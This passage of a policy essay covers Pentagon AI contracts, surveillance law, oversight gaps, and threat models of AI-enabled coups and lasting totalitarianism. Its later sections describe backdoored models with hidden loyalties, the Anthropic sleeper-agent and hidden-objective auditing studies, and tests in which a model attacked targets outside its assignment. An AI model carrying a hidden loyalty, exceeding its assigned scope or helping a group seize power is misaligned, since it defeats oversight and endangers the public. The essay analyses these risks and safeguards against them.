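The contract papers also show that the Pentagon wanted changes to the models. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in an amendment to the 2025 agreement that requested a version with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would decline as few requests as possible. A separate document showed that both sides had approved a version of that amendment on 6 February.

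OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause in an early draft, and that OpenAI rejected the wording and never signed it. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but doubtful as evidence that OpenAI agreed to provide one.

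Government agencies can have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But if a model almost never refuses, the contract is nearly the only limit on its use, and on a classified network the supplier may be unable to check whether the customer is following the contract.

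### Whether the punishment deterred other companies

Google had dropped its pledge on weapons a year before the designation, and OpenAI was negotiating an expanded contract at least three weeks before it. The order of events therefore does not establish that Google, OpenAI and the other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms because they had seen what happened to Anthropic. They might have signed the same agreements even if the Pentagon had parted with Anthropic quietly.

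Other suppliers may not be able to afford to refuse the Pentagon as Anthropic did. Anthropic told Lin that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, yet in November it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. Lin's injunction had protected it from much of the damage, and most of its customers were outside government. A smaller company that sold mainly to the Pentagon might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

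Drafts of the rivals' contracts would be better evidence. If the companies asked for firm limits before 27 February and dropped the request afterwards, they may plausibly have feared similar treatment. If they never asked, the designation probably made little difference. So far The Intercept has obtained only OpenAI's contract for classified networks, and is waiting for the government to release the others.

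## Laws, audits and the limits of oversight

A lawful-use clause restrains a government only as far as the law does, and only if someone outside the chain of command can detect a breach and act on it. Amodei's complaint about purchased data depends on what the statutes say.

### Data for sale

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in Carpenter v. United States that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. The ruling covered records that the government compels a company to produce. But phone apps collect similar records, brokers sell them, and agencies have argued that they don't need a warrant for data anyone can buy.

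*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a New York legal policy institute, lists the Defense Intelligence Agency among the buyers of phone location data. The Coast Guard has bought a tool that gathers and analyses social media posts. The agencies argue that a ban would handicap only the American government, since foreign spies and advertisers could still buy the same data, but the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people.

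Amodei was therefore largely right about the gap. In their common framework for handling purchased data, the intelligence agencies acknowledge the risk to privacy but leave the decision to each agency. The framework does not forbid them to buy records that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The agencies mostly check their own compliance, and a person whose records they bought will probably never find out. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban such purchases. The House passed a version in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

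### Foreign intelligence after the lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. There are nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Some targets talk to Americans, whose messages end up in the same database. Federal agents can search the database for an American's name without showing a court that the person has probably done anything wrong.

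The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected another extension by 198 votes to 218, yet collection continued. A special court approves the collection for a year at a time, and each approval stays valid even if the law expires. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (KIOS, 2026). An expiry date is supposed to force Congress to decide, but in this case collection can continue for nine months after the law expired.

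Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) reports that the powers used to target Americans living abroad expired along with Section 702. The older parts of the Act remain in force, so agents with evidence against a particular person can still ask the court for an individual order.

Congress cannot agree on whether agents should need a warrant to search the database for an American. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Congress that agents should not need separate permission to look at information the government had already collected lawfully. Supporters of a warrant requirement reply that the government was allowed to collect the information without a warrant because the target was a foreigner abroad, a reason that does not apply when agents search for an American. A compromise that passed the House in April would have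 required a lawyer's approval and a written justification for such searches, and punished deliberate misuse with up to five years in prison. It failed in the Senate, partly because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

Intelligence officials asked Congress in November to restore the law. As of 18 November, legislators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary from the anoni.net community. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

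### What the German court required

American privacy law mostly governs how officials obtain records. On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on what police may do with records they already hold. The case concerned police laws in Hesse, where police use Palantir's Gotham to analyse data, and in Hamburg, where they had not yet begun to use such software.

The court held that joining police records is a new intrusion on a person's right to control their own data, even if the police collected every record lawfully, because the combination can reveal things that no single record does. The intrusion becomes more serious as the police add more kinds of data and use more powerful methods. To justify a serious intrusion, the police need facts that point to a reasonably specific danger to something as important as life, physical safety or liberty. A legislature may set a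 lower threshold only if the law itself limits the data and methods the police may use.

Nora Hughes, the fictional woman whose records a platform joined, had missed a court hearing. A missed hearing would hardly justify searching a clinic's billing database together with her number-plate records, but a credible threat to someone's life might.

Both state laws failed the test because they let police analyse data to prevent serious crimes without requiring a specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately but gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, with tighter limits in the meantime. The ruling binds legislatures and police forces, and data protection commissioners can check that officers follow the resulting laws.

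The people who brought the German case did not have to prove that the police had searched for them. In the United States, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 in 2013 because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had intercepted their communications, which is very difficult to show when surveillance is secret. The German ruling governs how police use the software but does not address their dependence on the company that supplies it, and Hesse kept Palantir after changing its law.

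### Rules for weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define the appropriate level. Toh and Ayoub report that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Judgement about when, where and why to use the weapon may be enough.

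A US Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before the department develops it and again before fielding it. The department can waive this for an "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. In 2019 the department said that no weapon had ever been required to go through the review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true.

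The 2023 rewrite also loosened some of the wording. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that a system would minimise failures such as attacks on civilians, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence". The directive binds only the Defense Department, whose own officials check compliance. It does not assign responsibility for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. The defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, so a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is also agreeing to any that a later version permits.

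Most of the directive matters little for Maven, because a person approves each strike. Software that only finds and ranks targets seems to fall under a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in 2024. The memorandum requires agencies to test "high-impact" uses of AI and assess their risks, and bans a few uses. But an agency's AI chief can waive the safeguards for a year at a time, with no limit on renewals, if the safeguards would seriously impede critical operations. Agencies don't have to show Congress their lists of high-impact uses. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to change the memorandum.

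Congress has mostly asked for information instead of setting limits. The defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, why, and for how long. It also orders a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, due in 2027. If the Pentagon fails to report, the committees can hold hearings or withhold money, but the act doesn't give people harmed by a weapon a right to sue.

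The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026 during the Anthropic dispute, would go further. It would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills and bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The bill has not become law and will lapse if still pending when the new Congress convenes on 3 January. Its sponsors could try to attach similar provisions to the 2027 defence bill, which was in final negotiations in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

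The European Union's AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Poland's copy of Maven and the French intelligence service's new software are therefore outside the Act. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a platform sold to both an army and a police force comes under the Act when the police use it.

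The EU AI Act places some limits on police. It bans using AI to predict, from profiling alone, that a person will commit a crime. It also restricts live facial recognition in public places to listed purposes, such as finding a missing child, and normally requires a court or independent authority to approve the use first. National regulators enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined too.

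### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports independently on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to comply, according to War on the Rocks, a defence journal. He also ended contractor support for the office, which oversees 268 weapons systems, some of them heavily reliant on AI. Hegseth said the cuts removed redundant work. *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) called the office the department's "safety net" and warned that experienced testers were leaving. Guertin used to run the office, which gave him both knowledge of its work and a stake in the argument.

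The department's Responsible AI Office has taken on some AI testing, but it has lost staff too. Suppliers are filling part of the gap. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had relied on Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Industry leaders have also urged the Pentagon to let established suppliers certify their own software.

The few published results show why independent tests are needed. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow. Soldiers were correct 84% of the time. The models may have improved since, but with fewer testers the public is less likely to find out.

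The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023 to help commanders avoid killing civilians, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites these figures from the centre's unpublished annual report. The Pentagon also stopped work on a database of civilian harm. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

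The centre has built an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time for a civilian assessment by 97% in an Army exercise. A defence official said that a related tool in Maven gives civilians better protection. It may, but a faster assessment helps only if it is accurate and the commander heeds it, and the exercise result doesn't show whether either was the case. After the first phase of the war in Iran, Admiral Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, while Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents.

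Congress created some of these duties by law, and in July ten Democratic legislators told Hegseth that he might be breaking the law. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had already described the civilian protection work as largely "inactive". Such findings are useful evidence, but an inspector general can only recommend changes. The inspector general has since opened an audit of whether awards to defence start-ups complied with rules against improper influence, according to Banner and Backbone.

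### Congress and the contractors

Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they will be able to issue subpoenas as well as send letters. Their plans are still fairly general. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* noted that incoming committee chairs have announced close oversight of federal contracts. Robert Garcia, who expects to chair the House Oversight Committee, has advised the administration's associates to "lawyer up". Kristina Moore, a former congressional investigator, has made the more specific forecast that the committees will examine AI and drone policy.

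On 20 November 2026, six weeks before the new Congress, Trump signed an executive order on how federal contractors respond to congressional inquiries. Contractors must immediately tell the White House and the agency they work for about any request concerning their government work. They must also withhold communications that the executive branch decides are privileged. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* lists the possible penalties, which include losing contracts and being barred from new ones.

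If a committee asked Palantir what instructions ICE gave it about ELITE, the company would have to alert the White House, and the administration under investigation would decide which of its own messages the company should withhold. The duty to notify applies to every request, even one that involves nothing secret, although the order's stated reason is that officials can't share sensitive information with contractors if it may reach outsiders. That concern is real in classified work, and presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege.

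Courts may strike down the order. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called it "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026), the order does not cancel Congress's power to issue subpoenas or hold a company in contempt. A contractor could therefore be punished by either Congress or the executive branch.

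Agencies still have to impose the executive order's requirements on their suppliers. The budget office has to write guidance for the agencies but has no deadline, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026). The order may have most of its effect before either step is complete, since a company that depends on government contracts has an obvious reason to answer Congress slowly.

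### What an audit log can do

Karp says Palantir's software protects citizens from this kind of unchecked government. In February 2026 he told CNBC that critics of ICE should demand more Palantir, because the product "requires people to conform with Fourth Amendment data protection", as Banner and Backbone quoted him. He bases this argument on the platform's permissions and its logs of what users do.

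For Nora's case, a simplified log might look like this:

| Time | Account | Action | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Investigator 212 | Searched for "Nora Hughes" | Missed hearing |
| 09:15 | Investigator 212 | Opened joined profile, including clinic address | Missed hearing |
| 09:16 | Automatic | Sent alert for Mill Road, score 80 | Name on court list |
| 09:31 | Officer 87 | Opened alert | Missed hearing |

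If Investigator 212 were Nora's former husband, the log's entries could get him dismissed, and knowing that they exist might stop him from looking. The entries also show that the officer opened the alert but never checked where the address came from. But they don't show that the platform had joined the records of two different women, because nobody entered that as an event. They also don't show whether the clinic's records should have been on the platform.

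The agency that owns the log decides who reads it. Its administrators, internal auditors and inspector general normally can. A judge can order the agency to produce entries in a lawsuit, and Congress can demand them. Nora could ask for her records under the Privacy Act, but law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their files from such requests. The supplier may be unable to read the log without the agency's permission.

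Even willing auditors have too many search records to read. If 5,000 officers each make 40 searches a day, they produce 200,000 entries. Ten auditors who check 200 each would see 1% of them. Software can flag unusual entries for review, which helps catch an officer who is tracking his wife, but it is poorly suited to catching an abusive policy, because the searches a policy requires are no longer unusual once everyone follows it.

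Karp's argument is weakest on uses that officials have authorised. If an agency decides that every deportation officer may see addresses from health records, the permissions will let them, and the log will record their access as allowed. The agents who used ELITE to choose an apartment complex in Woodburn had valid accounts, and their field office had sent them. Data can also leave the platform, as the Medicaid file did when staff shared it in a chat.

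A system's permissions and logs may be incomplete. An Army memo of September 2025 listed "critical deficiencies" in a prototype battlefield communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says the problems were fixed immediately, and a prototype is not a fair sample of Palantir's products. Buyers should still test permissions and logs as they would any other feature.

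The best evidence for Karp comes from the FBI's searches of the Section 702 database. Those searches leave records, and Justice Department lawyers review samples of them and report violations to the surveillance court. In an opinion made public in 2023, the court described more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested at protests in 2020 and suspects in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The FBI then tightened its rules. The log worked because officials outside the FBI read it and answered to a court that could refuse to renew the programme, which gave the FBI much more reason to change than the log alone would have.

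Palantir's CEO, Alex Karp, seems to accept that software alone is not enough to oversee domestic uses of AI. He told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*, that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and that technology companies should agree on some themselves. But he prefers "wide license" for the Pentagon, arguing that China, Russia and Iran will build the same tools.

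### The White House accord

The companies' most prominent agreement on limits so far is a White House accord on what it called super intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

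The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a company dismissed its auditor, no regulator or citizen could take it to court for breaking the accord. A company that falsely claimed to be complying might face a case for deceiving customers or investors, but not for failing to have an audit.

The accord also leaves out most of the issues in surveillance and targeting. Palantir did not sign it. Its controls apply to the companies, not to the government that buys from them and decides whether to search a neighbourhood or strike a building. An outside auditor at a frontier lab might find a dangerous flaw in a model, but would have no authority to examine how ICE or Central Command uses it.

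### Comparing the remedies

Exit clauses address a government's dependence on its supplier, but they do not help the people whose records the government holds. Britain declined to use the exit clause in its NHS contract after a review reportedly concluded that leaving would be too disruptive, according to Banner and Backbone. Such a clause is worth little unless the government also pays to keep an alternative ready, for instance by rehearsing the transfer of its records every year.

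Independent testing would help catch mistakes. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to expand its testing office and extend realistic trials to more AI systems. The department would also have to agree on what to measure, since it lacks standard safety benchmarks for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Tests can measure errors, such as how often a system confuses a bus with a tank, but they can't determine whether the government should be looking for the people on a list.

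Public registers would help outsiders know what to ask about. Toh and Ayoub propose unclassified summaries of every high-impact system, with links to its contract and an account of how the agency manages the risks. This is cheap, and most of the information could be published without helping an enemy. But it depends on agencies labelling their systems honestly. The Department of Homeland Security treats ELITE as a tool for tidying up addresses, so a register confined to high-impact systems would leave it out. The Pentagon has also removed some contracts from public databases in recent years.

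Only court approval can stop an authorised use before it happens, which makes it the best protection against the state for people like Nora. Approval takes time, and judges could not approve every routine search, so the German approach of reserving the strictest conditions for the most intrusive analysis is probably more workable than requiring a warrant for everything. Secret courts hear mainly from the government, and ordinary courts often defer to it in wartime, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Anthropic case. No judge will approve individual strikes in a war, so targeting has to rely more on testing, trained reviewers and investigations afterwards.

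All of these remedies can miss what officials hide, so insiders who report wrongdoing matter. Two federal laws protect contractors' employees who report serious wrongdoing to Congress, and Trump's order did not change them. Tillipman pointed out that these laws protect the employee's job but not the company's contract. They also do not apply to the intelligence community, whose work outsiders have the least chance of seeing. Government employees are at risk too. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's protection centre, spoke out about the centre's dismantling and was then forced from his job.

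## How AI could concentrate power to a catastrophic degree

Courts, auditors and inspectors can do little unless somebody inside a government or company notices an abuse and either reports it or refuses to take part. Theorists who worry about AI and concentrated power think that leaders could come to need far fewer of these people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A ruler needs many people to carry out orders.
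2. Those people can refuse.
3. AI can do much of their work.
4. AI will obey whoever controls it, even when people would refuse.
5. A small group that controls enough AI can therefore seize power, or keep it, without broad support.

History supports the first two claims. Some evidence, mostly from office work, supports the third, and the evidence for the fourth is mixed. The fifth is still a prediction.

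### Why refusals matter

Even a dictator relies on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can turn on him, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted against it within hours. A special forces commander later testified that he was ordered to drag them out of their chamber before the vote and did not do so.

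Refusing to take part may achieve little if the ruler can find somebody else. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him and sent his troops into the city. Similarly, a protest by Google employees in 2018 led the company to end its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, but the project continued.

A plot is also harder to hide when more people are involved. Suppose 100 people have to know about a planned coup, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If software replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 82%. The true figures would differ because real plotters influence one another and choose accomplices they trust, but replacing even some of the participants would make a plot much easier to keep secret.

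### How much AI can replace today

Most of the evidence that software reduces the need for staff concerns jobs that involve sorting information. It includes the claim that Maven let a small targeting cell match a far larger one, and the drop in hiring at Chinese police departments that had bought facial recognition. ICE is a counterexample, because it hired thousands more people around the time ELITE appeared. Someone still has to drive to each address and make the arrest.

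Force is harder to automate. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Newer, smaller drones need far fewer, but no army has shown that machines can hold a city or guard thousands of prisoners without a large human staff. But a ruler would not have to replace everyone. A modest force of armed machines might be enough if it could do the few jobs people are most likely to refuse, such as firing on a crowd.

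People can also resist a government by going on strike, but strikes would be less effective if AI did most paid work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that income would then go mainly to the owners of capital and land, and that other people would find it increasingly hard to regain influence by working.

Whether AI would obey orders depends partly on its developers, who can train a model to refuse some of them. A military model that reliably refused to help with a coup could be a better check on power than frightened conscripts. The Pentagon has requested a model that rarely refuses, and whatever the reason for the request, such a model might be less likely to refuse to help with a coup.

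### Three routes to a coup

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power. It is mostly about future systems that outperform people at a wide range of tasks. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with systems openly loyal to him. The people who build a system could give it a hidden loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to get ahead in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

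Each route could run through a company, a government or both, as these invented examples show.

| Route | Through a company | Through a government | Through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A chief executive has the company's AI agents follow him over the board | A president replaces army units with machines that answer only to him | A supplier builds those machines to the president's specification |
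| Hidden loyalty | Executives train a model to favour them, then sell it to the army | A spy agency tampers with a model that other agencies use | Officials help a supplier hide the loyalty by waiving tests |
| Exclusive access | Executives keep the strongest model for their own use | A ministry takes over a lab's model and denies it to the legislature and courts | A lab gives its best model to one faction in the government |

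Open loyalty is the easiest to notice, so opponents have some chance to stop it before it is complete. But officials could introduce it gradually and justify each step with a sensible reason, such as cost or soldiers' safety. Some legal barriers are also low. For example, an American defence secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a developer could build a hidden loyalty into an AI model. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a developer can hide a simple trigger in a model. A loyalty that lasted for years and guided complicated plans would be much harder to build, and nobody has publicly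 demonstrated one.

Inspectors can sometimes find what a developer has hidden. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams did. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. Many government customers are more like the fourth team, because they do not see how a supplier trained its model.

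Hubinger's experiment suggests that the secret tampering the government's lawyers feared from Anthropic is technically feasible for any supplier. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Both precautions would protect a government that doesn't know which supplier might betray it.

### Exclusive access in practice

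Of the three routes, exclusive access has the clearest present-day counterpart. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework and that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. A lab's own staff may have access to something even stronger. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

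Such limits are reasonable when a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations. Releasing that model to everyone would help criminals as well as the engineers who fix the flaws. Giving trusted defenders access first lets them make repairs before attackers have the same tool.

The same restriction gives people with the full model an advantage over everyone else. They could use it to break into a rival ministry, a newspaper or an opposition party, and the victims would have only weaker tools for defence. No public evidence shows that anyone has used Astra this way, but outsiders can't easily check because they don't control who gets access or see what those people do with it.

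The danger depends on how long the advantage lasts. If competitors catch up in six months, a small group has little time to turn a better model into control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that faster growth could make a lead widen. In their toy example, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and one group is a single period ahead of another. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of

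e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

This factor is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, where size is e^t, it would stay at about 2.7. The example therefore relies on a growth rate that keeps rising, which AI has yet to produce in the economy as a whole. They also suggest other ways a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent, such as buying up scarce minerals or the best sites for power generation before others see their value.

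Access could extend beyond a handful of people at one company without being universal. Several agencies, a legislature's own technical staff and independent security researchers could all have it, and each group could inspect how the others use it. This would still shut out criminals, and a plotter would have to hide from people with equally good tools.

### Keeping power once they have it

A group that seized power would still face the problems that have ended earlier tyrannies. Totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, have typically fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum.

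The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, considered succession the most important of these. A founder's successors may not share his commitment, as happened with Gorbachev in the Soviet Union. A regime could try to keep future leaders loyal by isolating them from foreign ideas, but Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that a country that did this would fall dangerously behind freer rivals. He concluded that the main dangers were technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to keep up with.

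AI might let a regime keep enforcing its founder's wishes after he dies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that the officials enforcing those wishes would never become less loyal.

A frozen model, however, would gradually become worse at running the country as the world changed. If the regime updated it, somebody would have to decide which of its values to keep, and that would reopen the succession question in a different form. A regime might avoid this by having the old model check the new one, but nobody knows whether that would work over decades, let alone centuries.

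Better surveillance would help a regime suppress resistance. The Chinese studies suggest that facial recognition already makes unrest less likely, though with a wide margin of error. Better surveillance would do less to protect a regime from war. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that for totalitarianism to be stable, a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and political change, which no totalitarian state has come close to doing.

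Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more (Econlib, 2008). If the risk is spread evenly, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 0.5% over a century. He called the estimate a guess, and made it long before today's AI. If the theorists are right about AI, much of the risk would fall in the coming decades.

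### The case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some future dangers might require the kind of surveillance a tyrant would want. His main example is a technology that lets one person destroy a city with materials that are easy to buy. Threats of punishment would not stop everybody. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city anyway, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and police who caught 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

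States would therefore have to catch people while they were preparing an attack. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI would monitor continuously. When the software detected suspicious activity, a human officer would review the recording and decide how to respond. The system would cost $140 per person per year, or roughly 1% of the world's economic output. Governments would also have to cooperate, because a country that refused to monitor its people could become a base for attacks on the rest.

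He did not conclude that the world should build this monitoring system. He warned that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. But he argued that waiting also has risks, because the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. A government that built it in calm conditions might also include better safeguards than one that built it in a panic.

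Caplan took the opposite view, warning that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could easily prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. Which of them is right depends largely on whether anyone will discover a cheap and easy means of mass destruction, and there is no reliable way to estimate how likely that is. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that surveillance can expose a bioterrorist or a group planning a coup as well as a dissident.

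Bostrom's smaller proposals seem a more sensible place to start. They include tracking dangerous biological materials, checking the customers of companies that sell them, and monitoring scientists inside high-risk laboratories. These measures would cover a few thousand workplaces instead of billions of people. For broader systems, he suggested requiring several independent bodies to approve any access to the data. This is a stronger safeguard than the permissions on Palantir's platforms, which the customer sets.

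### Obstacles to an AI-enabled coup

Plotters would face rivals with their own AI. A general with loyal drones might have to fight other units, and a lab's executives would have to contend with competing labs and the intelligence services. These rivals are probably the best protection at present. The Pentagon now has several suppliers of general-purpose models for its classified networks, so a hidden loyalty in one model would not affect every model.

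That protection is weaker wherever the rivals share a supplier. Maven is spreading through the US armed forces, and if its map showed the same false information to officers in different services, they might all fail to notice a plot. Rivals, such as a president and a chief executive who now check each other's power, can also decide to cooperate.

Automated systems are also brittle, as Maven's trouble recognising tanks in snow showed. Such an error could ruin a coup, which happens only once and in confusing circumstances that nobody can fully rehearse. This brittleness offers less protection against a government that already holds power, because it can try a new system in one city, correct the mistakes and then extend it to the next.

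Plotters also face the risk that the AI might not do what they want. In British government tests, an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A plotter who relied on such a system would be taking a large risk, and would put everyone else at risk too. A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the machines and could not easily use people to control them.

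Armies and data centres also depend on workers whom machines cannot yet replace. Engineers repair the machines, drivers deliver fuel, and companies in several countries make the chips. If enough of these people stopped working, an automated force would start to break down, though that could take months. Meanwhile, a regime with working weapons could threaten the people it needed. This obstacle to seizing power should shrink as robots improve.

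Spreading powerful AI would make it harder for any one group to dominate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend keeping data centres, chip production and access to leading models spread across many groups. But they also warn that technological progress could make engineered diseases cheaper to produce and that drones may favour attackers over defenders. Giving every small group the strongest tools might make a coup less likely but a pandemic more likely. That is a reason to share access among accountable institutions and be much more careful about giving it to everyone.

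### When concentration counts as catastrophe

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. They would class AI surveillance that helped a government control hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, and a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as existential.

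According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), anyone claiming a permanent loss of control must show that people have lost meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it. Evidence that they have lost influence today doesn't establish that they can't recover it. Each stage needs its own evidence, from the first failure to the collapse of whatever might have reversed it.

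Their definition concerns humanity's influence as a whole and doesn't specify how people share it. If a dictator took power in a coup and made every important decision, humanity would in a sense still be in control, because the dictator is human. To cover rule by a few, the definition would also have to require that influence be spread widely enough for people outside the ruling group to challenge decisions and replace those who make them.

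Their distinction between a disaster and its permanence is still useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a small group uses AI to seize power in a major country, and a 95% chance that people would eventually remove it. The chance of permanent rule is then 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. If better surveillance cut the chance of removal to 80%, the risk of permanent rule would rise to 2%, even if a coup became no more likely. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that tools for keeping power can matter as much as tools for taking it. The calculation leaves out a gradual loss of influence without a coup, which Sienicki and Sienicki count separately.

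MacAskill and Moorhouse use a looser standard, under which the risk of a stable world dictatorship would count as one of humanity's major challenges even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. This standard is more practical for deciding what to prevent, since nobody could prove in advance that a regime would last forever. The stricter test is a better guard against exaggeration, because anyone who predicts permanent rule must explain what would prevent each of the things that have ended past dictatorships.

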